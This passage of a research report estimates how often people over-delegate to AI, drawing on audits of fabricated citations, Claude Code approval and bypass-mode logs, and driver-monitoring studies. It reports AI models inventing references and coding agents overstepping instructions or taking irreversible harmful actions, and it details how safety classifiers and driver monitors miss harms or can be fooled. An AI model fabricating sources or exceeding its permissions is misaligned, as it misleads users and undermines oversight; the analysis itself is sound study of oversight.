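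The audit found 4,046 fabricated references. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025. In 2026, up to 18 February, it was one in 277. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, as in the audit by Zhao and colleagues.

The two audits agree on the trend but report very different rates. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) gives Topaz's rate for the last quarter of 2025 as 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. Multiplying Zhao's rate for PubMed Central by the number of references per paper converts it to the same unit.

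| | Zhao and colleagues, August 2025 | Topaz and colleagues, October to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| References per paper (whole audit) | 51.3 | 50.8 |
| Fabricated references per paper | 0.139 | 0.0051 |
| Fabricated references per 10,000 papers | about 1,390 | 51 |

Zhao's figure is 27 times as high as Topaz's. This ratio is slightly too high because Zhao's percentage applies only to academic references with a title. Untitled references made up 18.2% of Zhao's whole dataset, and if their share is similar in PubMed Central, the ratio falls to about 22. The gap is smaller if we count papers instead of references. The share of PubMed Central papers with a few unmatched references rose by 1.4 percentage points, or about one paper in 70, compared with Topaz's one in 458 for 2025.

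The most obvious explanation is that the audit covered only references with a PubMed identifier. Topaz and colleagues checked 97.1 million of 125.6 million references and excluded the other 28.5 million, or about 11.5 per paper. An invented paper has no PubMed identifier, so a reference to one could enter the audit only if it carried another paper's identifier. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) argues that publishers or PubMed Central add most of these identifiers, sometimes by matching a reference to the wrong paper, and that most fabrications are therefore among the excluded references.

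The exclusion could explain the whole gap. The excluded references would have to contain about 0.133 fabrications per paper, so about 1.2% of them would be fabricated (0.133 ÷ 11.5). That is roughly 90 times the rate among the references Topaz checked, but the exclusion would produce a difference that large if about 96% of fabricated references had no PubMed identifier.

The hand check by Zhao's students is also hard to reconcile with Topaz's lower figure. If Topaz's rate applied to all references, fewer than four of the 100 unmatched PubMed Central references should have been fabrications, but the result was broadly in line with Zhao's estimate. Zhao's figure is therefore probably much closer to the true level in PubMed Central, and Topaz's is a minimum.

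Other differences may contribute. Topaz and colleagues estimated that 91% of the references they flagged were fabricated, but they did not estimate how many fabrications they missed. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which publishes medical reviews, told Retraction Watch that their letter lacked considerable detail about the methods. The direct test would count how many of Zhao's unmatched PubMed Central references carry a PubMed identifier, but nobody seems to have published that count.

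### How 17.0% became 0.144%

An audit's errors in reading references can be far larger than the rate it is trying to measure. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. A reader asked how this figure fitted with the paper's own breakdown of errors, and İlter re-examined the data. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), the corrected version published in November, withdrew the figure.

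The first audit took its citations from the text of PDF files. PDF extraction often loses spaces, so a DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) could run into the words after it. When this happened, İlter's program looked up the whole string, found nothing, and labelled the DOI a hallucination. The program also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, which held a third of the references.

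None of the 939 citations that the first audit had flagged as phantoms was a fabricated reference. The new audit automatically verified 652 of them as real works. Another 208 matched no reference in the authors' files and were probably fragments of tables and captions.

For the new audit, İlter extracted 9,281 references from the source files used to typeset the papers and excluded 269 that could not be checked or were web pages, software or similar items. Automatic searches verified 8,645 of the remaining 9,012, and 41 more were real works with a faulty identifier. İlter reviewed the last 326 individually with help from the AI model Claude, and no second person checked the verdicts. İlter judged 13 to be fabricated, which is 0.144% of the 9,012. Four others remained unresolved, and if all were fabricated the rate would be 0.189%.

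The first audit had therefore missed all 13 fabrications while flagging hundreds of real works. Nine of the 13 were in papers from which it had extracted nothing.

Most of the fabrications combined real and invented details. One cited a real paper, Self-Refine, and gave its correct arXiv number, but invented the authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. An author who only clicked on the number would have found a real paper, so a fabricated reference can occasionally pass a quick check. Zhao's matching rule would probably also accept this reference, because the false title begins with the real one.

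İlter's mistake does not carry over directly to Zhao's estimates. A program that misreads the same share of references every year raises the baseline and the later figure equally, so subtracting the baseline removes the error. Zhao and colleagues also took most of their arXiv references from authors' source files. However, an error that grew over time would not cancel out, nor would any such error in an audit without a baseline.

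Both audits fit a pattern in which most papers have no fabrications and a minority have a few, though their conclusions about the distribution seem to disagree. İlter found 11 of the 13 fabrications in two papers and none in 46 of the 50, and concluded that they cluster. But those two papers had 336 and 194 references, so only about 2% of each list was fabricated. Zhao and colleagues would have put both in their group of papers with few unmatched references.

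The clustering also makes İlter's rate less certain than its 95% confidence interval of 0.08% to 0.25% suggests, because the interval is calculated as if each reference were independent. One more paper with seven fabrications would have raised the rate by half. A sample of 50 papers cannot rule out Zhao's 0.39% for arXiv.

Ready-made checking tools also raise many false alarms. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five of them on 104 references, 71 of which were real. Each tool wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the real references. If 0.3% of references in an archive were fabricated, even the tool with the fewest false alarms would flag more than 90 real references for every fabricated one. Audits that rely on such tools need either a hand check or a statistical correction for the tools' errors.

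### Conference papers checked by hand

Several teams have used software to flag suspicious references, then checked them by hand. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from three conferences on language technology (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. Their software flagged 2,950 papers, and the manual check found fabricated references in 295 of them. The number of such papers rose from 20 in 2024 (0.28%) to 275 in 2025 (2.59%), and their share reached 3.7% at EMNLP 2025, the last of the six meetings. These are minimum figures because the software looked mainly at references to arXiv and to the conferences' own archive.

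*Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) found 30 fabricated references in 14 computing education papers. At the field's main US conference, the number of fabricated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when they appeared in 2.3% of papers. Of the 30, 13 were entirely invented, and the other 17 gave the title of a real work with at least some false authors. An audit that checks only titles would miss most of these 17.

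Results for similar conferences can differ widely. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found invalid citations in 1.61% of 2025 papers at leading AI and security conferences. According to *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), Russinovich and colleagues found at least two likely fabrications in about one in twenty 2025 papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security. Their rate is about three times as high even though it excludes papers with a single fabrication. Xu and colleagues compared only titles, whereas Russinovich's tool also compares authors and other details, which may explain part of the difference.

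### From fabricated references to unchecked ones

None of these rates is a base rate of over-delegation. Like the court figures, they leave out unchecked references that happened to be real, and their denominators also include references that authors found without AI. If all fabrications come from AI, then

share of references that are fabricated = share that are unchecked AI suggestions × chance that an unchecked suggestion is fabricated

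The second factor varies widely between tools. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which models fabricated 19.9% to 91.4% of the references they generated. By contrast, *OpenBioRQ* (2026) found that AI agents working on biomedical questions invented 0.7% of the identifiers they cited. The table applies these error rates to PubMed Central.

| Chance that an AI suggestion is fabricated | Unchecked AI suggestions as a share of all references, using Zhao's rate | The same, using Topaz's rate |
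|---|---|---|
| 91.4% | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| 19.9% | 1.4% | 0.05% |
| 0.7% | 39% | 1.4% |

The last row shows that a fabrication rate reveals little when authors use accurate tools. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, checked 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two AI search tools for academic papers, and found no fabrications. An author could paste in all 100 without looking at any of them, and an audit would still find no fabrications.

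To turn the share in the table into a base rate, we would have to divide it by the share of all references that AI suggested, including those that authors checked. Suppose 1.4% of references are unchecked AI suggestions. If AI suggested 5% of all references, authors left 28% of its suggestions unchecked. If AI suggested half of all references, they left 2.8% unchecked. In a survey of researchers by Xu and colleagues, 87.2% of respondents reported using AI tools in their work, but we cannot infer from this how many of their references come from AI.

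Audits that check only whether references exist miss real references that do not support the claims they are cited for. In *OpenBioRQ*, an AI judge decided that 15.9% of the agents' real citations had this problem. An author who read the abstracts would catch many of these errors. They are weak evidence of AI use, though, because people make them too. CIDRAP cites reviews that found some kind of error in about a quarter of references in medical journals.

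Some fabricated references do not come from AI. *From existence checking to semantic auditing* notes that paper mills, businesses that sell fake research papers, were using invented references long before chatbots. Zhao's subtraction removes this kind of fabrication only if it has stayed at its 2022 level, and Topaz and colleagues could not separate it from careless AI use. An author may also copy a fabricated reference from another paper or from Google Scholar, which shows a lack of checking but not delegation to AI.

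It is uncertain how common fabrication was before chatbots. Xu and colleagues, who counted any citation they could not trace as invalid, found invalid citations in an average of 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024. That is more than half the 2025 figure, although the 2023 and 2024 papers already include some AI use. Denny and colleagues counted only citations with provably false details, and in papers going back to 2021 they found none before 2025. Resnik and Hosseini, in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* (2026), also suppose that people rarely invent references themselves. If they are right, most of the older invalid citations are probably garbled references to real works.

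## Product logs: how often users let coding agents act without approval

Companies that make coding agents can observe one kind of checking as it happens by logging how users respond when the agent asks for permission to act. Unlike court records and audits of papers, these logs include unchecked actions that turned out fine.

### What the user sees

Claude Code can read and edit files and run shell commands on the programmer's own computer. Shell commands are typed instructions that can do almost anything, from testing a program to erasing a disk. In Manual mode, the default on every plan until August 2026, Claude Code shows a permission prompt asking for the user's approval before it makes most edits, shell commands and network requests.

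The user can approve the action once, refuse it, or choose "Yes, don't ask again". According to Anthropic's documentation, this last choice lasts until the session ends for file edits, and permanently for a shell command in the same project. Claude Code saves the permanent approvals as allow-rules, which are lines in a settings file that let it run matching commands without asking. Users can also write these rules by hand. A rule for "npm test" only lets the agent run a project's tests, but a rule for any command that begins with "python" is far broader, because a Python script can delete files or send them to a stranger.

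Users can also change how much the agent asks by switching modes, which Anthropic describes as follows:

- In accept-edits mode, the agent edits files in the project folder without asking, and can also move or delete them there.
- In plan mode, it researches the task and writes a plan, and normally edits nothing until the user approves.
- In auto mode, a second AI model called the classifier decides whether an action may run. Reading files and editing inside the project skip the classifier.
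- In bypass mode, there are no permission prompts and no automated check in their place, apart from a few exceptions such as commands that would delete critical folders.

One way to start bypass mode is to type "--dangerously-skip-permissions", so few people can be using it by accident.

Other coding agents offer similar choices. GitHub (2026) lists Default, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot for its Copilot agent in the code editor VS Code, and Cursor, a rival editor, has a mode called Run Everything. The more permissive modes appeal to users because approval requests can be frequent. In Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1 111 Autopilot Preview* (2026), a reporter using the default setting got nine approval requests in one test and 13 in another, including one each time the agent checked a word count. One of the 18 software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno,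 Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that in roughly 20% of sessions, users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve, a setting that lets the agent act without the user approving each action. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

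Users probably come to trust the agent more with experience, but that may not explain the whole rise. The data cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been keener on automation from the start. Some newcomers may also have stayed in Manual mode because they hadn't yet changed the default.

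More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed.

That is plausible, but users don't always interrupt as a safety check. The most common reason was to supply missing context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some users interrupted because they already had what they needed. In the 91% of turns without an interruption, the log doesn't show whether the user was watching closely or was away.

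*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar interruption rate in an independent dataset of almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to public logging. About 69% of the sessions were from Claude Code. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they pushed back after seeing the result, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure. Because these developers objected to finished work about ten times as often as they interrupted it, a log of approvals and interruptions misses most of their supervision.

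Anthropic concludes from its data that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that users grant models less freedom than the models can handle. It has three main pieces of evidence:

- The longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that existing models could already have worked for longer.
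- Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.
- The evaluation group METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate.

Anthropic warns that METR's five-hour figure measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs, so it is not directly comparable to the 45 minutes. The 50% success rate matters more for over-delegation, because an agent that fails half of its five-hour tasks may be worth leaving alone for an afternoon, but someone has to check its work. Over-delegation can also be common even if users, on average, give agents less autonomy than they can handle. For example, one user may approve every trivial command by hand while another runs an agent in bypass mode on a live database.

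Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* examined Claude Code data from companies that use Jellyfish's software. It classed a turn as having low supervision if the person was active for at most 30% of the time. Among the shortest 90% of turns, 9% had low supervision, compared with 83% of the longest 0.1%. Much of this follows from the definitions. A turn lasts until the person next does something, so a long turn can hardly contain much human activity, and someone who silently watches the screen counts as inactive. Jellyfish also found a run of over three hours in which the agent was waiting for an automated process to finish.

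### Five figures from August 2026

Anthropic published a second set of figures on 7 August in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The figures are easy to mix up, but they count different things.

| Figure | Unit of count | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | Permission prompts | The user approved the action |
| 39% | Plans presented for approval | The user rejected the plan |
| 25% | Interactive sessions | The session started in bypass mode |
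| 62% | Users | The person had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command |
| 49.5% | Active command-line users, June 2026 | The person had manually created an allow-rule for shell commands |

We can't convert one of these figures into another. If 25% of sessions start in bypass mode, a quarter of users might always use it, or all users might use it a quarter of the time. The 62% includes both people who leave bypass mode on all day and anyone who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless test command. The 25% also doesn't show a change since February, because full auto-approve may include sessions that became fully automatic in some other way.

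The 97% approval rate covers only prompts that appeared, so people who have switched prompts off barely affect it. The rate can therefore fall when a user delegates more. Suppose a user gets 100 prompts, approves 97 and refuses three. The user then adds an allow-rule that covers 80 of the approved commands. The user approves 17 of the remaining 20 prompts, so the approval rate drops to 85% even though the user now checks far fewer actions.

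Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported an approval rate of 93%. The rise to 97% could mean that users became less careful, that better models proposed fewer bad commands, or that the mix of users and prompts changed.

How broad the allow-rules are matters more than how many users have one. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for programs such as Python that allow nearly as much. If these are shares of all active command-line users, almost half let the agent run nearly any command without approval in Manual mode. If they are shares of users with a rule, the figure falls to about 24% of all active command-line users. The first reading fits better because the 5% and 43% nearly add up to the 49.5% who have a rule, but the wording does not rule out the second.

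We can't tell from public settings files how many users let coding agents run a broad range of commands without approval. In a study published in January, the security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public GitHub projects. Of these, 14.5% allowed any Python command, 14.4% allowed any command for the JavaScript program Node, and 2.6% allowed the agent to open a shell and run anything. At most 31.5% of files therefore had one or more of these permissions. UpGuard also found that 22.2% of the files let the agent delete files without asking, while only 1.1% contained any rule forbidding an action. The share of users with a broad rule could be much higher than the share of files, because one person can have ten settings files and a broad rule in only one. The sample is also unusual, because developers normally keep this file out of public view.

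### A perfect reviewer would also approve almost everything

Many users may well approve prompts by reflex, as Anthropic argues, but the 97% approval rate it cites is poor evidence of this. The table shows how four invented reviewers would handle 1,000 prompts, one of which should be refused.

| Reviewer | Bad request refused? | Acceptable requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Yes | 0 | 99.9% |
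| Approves everything | No | 0 | 100% |
| Fussy but alert | Yes | 29 | 97% |
| Fussy and inattentive | No | 30 | 97% |

The approval rates of the best and worst possible reviewers differ by a tenth of a percentage point. Two reviewers can both approve 97% of requests even if one catches the one request that matters and the other misses it.

An approval rate of 97% would prove over-approval only if more than 3% of prompts deserved refusal. If 5% did, users would have approved at least two of every five bad requests. Nobody has published the share that deserves refusal, but automated reviewers give a rough idea of it.

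OpenAI's coding agent Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area that limits what its commands can reach, and needs approval to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to an AI reviewer, which refused seven, or about 1% of those it reviewed. Cursor's classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews. The two systems review different selections of actions, and both can raise false alarms or miss real problems.

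OpenAI also tested its reviewer on a sample of requests from March 2026 that users inside the company had approved. The reviewer accepted 99.1% of them. If all its decisions were correct, these users had wrongly approved about nine requests in 1,000. But some of its rejections may have been mistaken, and it probably accepted some requests it should have rejected, since it accepted almost 10% of a set of synthetic cases in which the agent overstepped its instructions.

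If around 1% of Claude Code permission prompts are bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%, which is more than users approve now. So users must refuse many prompts for reasons other than danger, such as not liking the approach.

The same point applies to plans, because a user who wants to change one can choose "No, keep planning", which presumably counts as a rejection. A plan also contains many choices to disagree with. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, estimates that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, so we would expect them to reject plans much more often than single commands. The 39% figure is evidence that users don't agree to everything, but it doesn't show that they should refuse more commands.

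Users may also read a command carefully before approving it, so an approval doesn't show that they failed to check. Approving without reading is over-delegation if *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*. Suppose reading a command takes five seconds (*c*), one command in 1,000 is harmful (*p*), and reading always exposes the harm (*d* = 1). Reading is then worthwhile if a harmful command would make the user lose more than about 83 minutes of work (*L*). If reading exposes only one harmful command in five, the threshold rises to about seven hours.

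Reading an approval prompt often fails to reveal the harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. Approving without reading could therefore be reasonable in a test project that takes an hour to rebuild, but over-delegation on a company's live database. An approval log would record the same click in both cases.

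Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People may not want to admit to carelessness, so the true rates of skimming and default approval could be higher. Response times would help, because someone who approves a long command in half a second can't have read it, but Anthropic's published figures don't include them.

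### Sandboxes, throwaway projects and later review

Bypass mode may be a sensible choice inside a sandbox that holds nothing valuable, even if it looks alarming in a log. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. If respondents behave as they say, sessions without approval are concentrated where mistakes do less harm.

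If four-fifths of bypass sessions run in sandboxes or throwaway projects where checking isn't worthwhile, bypass mode accounts for over-delegation in 5% of all sessions. If only one-fifth do, it accounts for over-delegation in 20%. Total over-delegation could exceed 25%, the share of sessions that use bypass mode, because people in the other 75% can click through prompts or rely on a broad allow-rule.

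Most individual actions carry little risk, but the risk adds up over a session without approvals. In a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that use Claude through Anthropic's public interface for developers, Anthropic found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. In the June study, a typical Claude Code session had about four turns, with around ten actions per turn. If 0.8% of those 40 actions were irreversible, independently of each other, about 27% of sessions would contain at least one. The true share for coding is probably lower, because irreversible actions cluster in certain jobs, such as sending emails to customers.

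A programmer may also let the agent write code freely, then review every line after the session before using it. Developers in *SWE-chat* saved only 59.4% of the code their agents produced, although the agents had rewritten some of the rest. Anthropic can't see whether people later use or discard the code from a session, so a person may still be reviewing the work of an agent that looks autonomous in its data.

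The published shares also leave out some unsupervised work. The 25% covers only interactive sessions, but programmers can also start Claude Code from a script. They then have to grant permissions in advance, because nobody is there to answer a prompt. According to the June study, non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity, so the share of all work that runs without approval could be well above 25%.

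### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Reports of damage can't show on their own whether unapproved actions cause more trouble, because they don't count the sessions without damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that automatic approval played a part in 80 of them (28%). This is close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode, but the similarity doesn't show that bypass mode adds little risk. The reports are not a sample of Claude Code sessions, and people who report a deleted folder may not mention their settings.

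Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode more directly. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

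These are shares of flagged sessions. To work out how often each mode leads to serious harm, we would also need to know what share of its sessions was flagged. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, and missed no serious harm. Serious unintended harm would then occur in 0.063% of manual sessions and 0.072% of auto mode sessions, so manual approval would be slightly safer. If both modes were flagged at the same rate, auto mode would be safer.

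Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was still optional in May and June. People who opted in may have worked on different projects or written clearer instructions. Auto mode does not currently support older models such as Opus 4.5, and if that was already true then, the manual group would include sessions with less reliable models. On the other hand, Anthropic says that auto mode lets Claude work for longer, and longer sessions have more opportunities for harm, which would make auto mode look worse than it is.

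Even a fair comparison would not isolate how well people read prompts, because a session with manual approval can still include actions that ran without a prompt under a broad allow-rule, such as one for "python". Auto mode sets such rules aside and sends the commands to the classifier. Part of the gap could therefore come from rules that users created months earlier. That would also be over-delegation if the stakes were high, but of a different kind from careless clicking.

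The direction of the result is still believable, because 1,053 paid testers in a separate Anthropic experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. But a comparison with typical users does not show that the classifier is better than a careful user. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, the classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

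### What other companies have published

Only Anthropic seems to have published the share of sessions that run without approval. GitHub describes its three permission levels but gives no usage figures with them. The closest other figure comes from OpenAI, where Trębacz and colleagues report that most internal Codex desktop use was in Auto-review mode by the end of April 2026. They measured use in tokens, the small units of text a model processes. One session that runs all night can use as many tokens as dozens of short ones, so most of the tokens could come from a minority of sessions or users.

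OpenAI also found that a "sizable minority" of its internal users let Codex run every command that begins with "python" outside the sandbox. These users work at an AI company and presumably know what Python can do, which makes it less likely that the broad permissions in Claude Code come only from beginners who don't understand them.

The companies also count interruptions differently, with OpenAI counting per action and Cursor per chat. In OpenAI's snapshot, Auto-review stopped to ask the user three times in 10,000 actions. In its own Auto-review mode, Cursor reports at least one interruption in about 7% of chats. If a Codex session had 40 actions, OpenAI's rate would mean a stop in about 1% of sessions. The remaining difference could come from stricter rules, longer chats or riskier work, so it doesn't show which company's users are more careful.

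All these companies have an interest in the results. Anthropic published its August figures when it announced that auto mode would become the default, a decision that is easier to justify if people review prompts badly. It also reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, which is a selling point. OpenAI presented its figures along with a similar product. UpGuard sells security services, so it has an incentive to make permissive settings look dangerous. The numbers may still be right, but outsiders can't recalculate the Anthropic and OpenAI figures, and those two companies decide which ones to release.

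### The new default breaks the series

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Before then, a session with no approvals usually meant that the user had changed a setting, but now the user may have just left the default in place. A later version of Claude Code extended the default to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, which created a second break in the data. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

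After these changes, a rise in the share of sessions without manual approval would not show that people had become more trusting. The approval rate also measures something different, because auto mode no longer prompts users about routine commands. The remaining prompts come mostly from rules that users set themselves or from repeated blocks by the classifier (three in a row or 20 in a session), so a larger share of them warrant refusal. The approval rate might therefore fall below 97% even if users read the prompts no more carefully than before.

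The new default mainly affects people who had never chosen a mode, most of whom were still approving actions by hand. Users who had set bypass mode as their default keep it unless they accept a one-time offer to switch. The change may therefore have reduced human checking among the users who checked the most, while leaving many of the least cautious users in bypass mode.

Whether that counts as more over-delegation depends on how reliable the agent and the classifier are together. If the classifier misses 17% of harmful commands, the chance that one gets through falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 6,000. In the earlier example, five seconds of reading would then be worthwhile only if the user would lose more than about eight hours of work to a harmful command, up from 83 minutes. Users could then reasonably stop reading prompts for many everyday tasks. For high-stakes changes to live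 systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions.

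## Driver monitoring: how often drivers stop watching under partial automation

Drivers using partial automation must watch the road the whole time, so driving data have a fixed standard for checking, unlike the logs of coding agents. Cars also record miles and minutes, which supply the denominator, and many have sensors that measure a proxy for attention, such as force on the steering wheel or the direction of the driver's gaze.

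### What the sensors count as attention

Older systems measure torque, the slight turning force that a driver's hands put on the steering wheel. These systems warn an attentive driver whose hands rest still on the wheel, but a driver who is reading a text message can avoid the warning by nudging the wheel every few seconds. In the 2020 Tesla Model 3, tapping the turn-signal stalk or toggling a dial also worked, according to *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that car insurers fund.

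Newer systems use a camera to estimate where the driver is looking. This is a more direct measure of whether the driver is watching the road, but two fatal crashes in early 2024 show how it can fail. Each involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E running BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, and the NTSB obtained the monitoring data from both cars.

BlueCruise alerted drivers after they had looked away from the road for five straight seconds, and a 0.2-second glance back reset the timer. A driver who alternated 4.9 seconds on a screen with 0.2 seconds on the road would therefore never get an alert, despite watching the road only 4% of the time.

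In the San Antonio crash, the driver was following directions to a charging station. The NTSB calculated that he looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, and he received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. According to the NTSB's analysis, during the last five seconds he looked at the console for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The factual chapter of its report gives a lower figure, with at most 0.4 seconds in total spent looking at the road. Ford's software rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

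None of his glances at the console in those five seconds lasted more than two seconds, the maximum US federal guidelines recommend for a single glance. A count of glances over that limit would therefore be zero, although he spent 80% of the time looking away.

In the Philadelphia crash, the software recorded the driver as looking towards the windshield throughout the last five seconds. An image from two seconds before impact shows her holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel, and the NTSB concluded that she was probably using her phone. When investigators put another person in the same position and had him look at a phone there, the software consistently classed his gaze as "Front Windshield". The driver was also impaired by alcohol, which Ford had not designed the monitor to detect.

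A count of inattentive drivers based on this software would have missed both drivers at the moment of impact. Some newer rules add up short glances away from the road. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European safety-rating programme Euro NCAP expects a warning when a driver has looked away for ten of the last 30 seconds. The San Antonio driver was well past that limit.

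### Distraction in a 2017 Volvo

Researchers can avoid some of these errors by watching video of the driver. IIHS and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did this in two studies released in September 2024, both using cars that are now old.

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (*Rinse and repeat*, 2024) studied 29 volunteers from the Boston area who each borrowed a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks between November 2016 and May 2019. The car's partial automation, Pilot Assist, required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and checked this with a torque sensor. Analysts coded video of highway driving and counted drivers as distracted when they were using a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming or handling objects. Volvo's dealers updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups.

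| Group | Weeks | Distracted, driving manually | Distracted, with Pilot Assist | Hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 1–2 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 1.6 |
| A | 3–4 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 1–2 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 2.4 |
| B | 3–4 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 1–2 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.0 |
| C | 3–4 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

The IIHS finding that drivers were distracted more than 30% of the time comes from Group C. The same nine people were distracted 15% to 19% of the time when they drove manually. The difference, about 15 to 17 percentage points, is the effect of automation. The total under automation is the relevant figure for a base rate of over-delegation, because a driver with poor habits still has a duty to watch.

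However, the 30% doesn't measure time with eyes off the road. Across all their driving, with and without automation, group C held a phone 9.0% of the time but manipulated one only 0.5% of the time. They spent another 4.1% eating or drinking. People can hold a phone or drink coffee while looking ahead, so the total probably includes some time when they were watching. It also leaves out daydreaming, which a camera can't detect.

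According to the news release, all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it. In the paper, this is true of groups A and B only in the second half of the month. In the first half they were less distracted with the system on, perhaps because they didn't trust it yet. The figures for the second half are also based on very little driving. Group B's 24.7% comes from a total of about 36 minutes of driving by ten people.

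Group C accounts for about 26 of the 31.5 hours with Pilot Assist, so the overall result depends on how the groups are weighted. If they are weighted by hours, drivers were distracted 29% of the time with Pilot Assist and 15% without it. If each group counts equally, the figures are 18% and 14%.

We can't tell why group C was so different. Its members had the newest software, but the researchers had also recruited them for heavy highway use. Their training also emphasised the system's benefits, while groups A and B heard more about its limitations.

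People who code video by hand can also make mistakes. IIHS first reported that ten drivers of the Volvo were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the beginning. According to a notice on IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), staff later found coding errors, recoded all the Volvo footage and corrected the figure to more than three times as likely.

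### Warnings in a 2020 Tesla

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 to each of 14 people for a month. None had used partial automation before, and 12 were men. At the time, Tesla's Autopilot monitored drivers only through steering torque, although the cars already had a camera facing the driver. If a driver ignored the first reminder, the alerts became louder and more prominent. As a last resort, Autopilot slowed the car and locked the driver out of the system for the rest of the trip.

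The 14 drivers covered slightly more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, over 1,233 trips.

| Unit of count | Warnings | Escalations | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 3,858 | 72 | 16 |
| Per 1,000 miles | about 320 | 6 | 1.3 |
| Per trip | 3.1 | 0.06 | 0.013 |
| Per driver in the month | 276 | 5.1 | 1.1 |

The warning rate of one every three miles may overstate how inattentive these drivers were. In about half of the warnings the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, and most warnings went no further than the initial reminder. Autopilot locked out four of the 14 drivers (29%), but only 1.3% of trips had a lockout.

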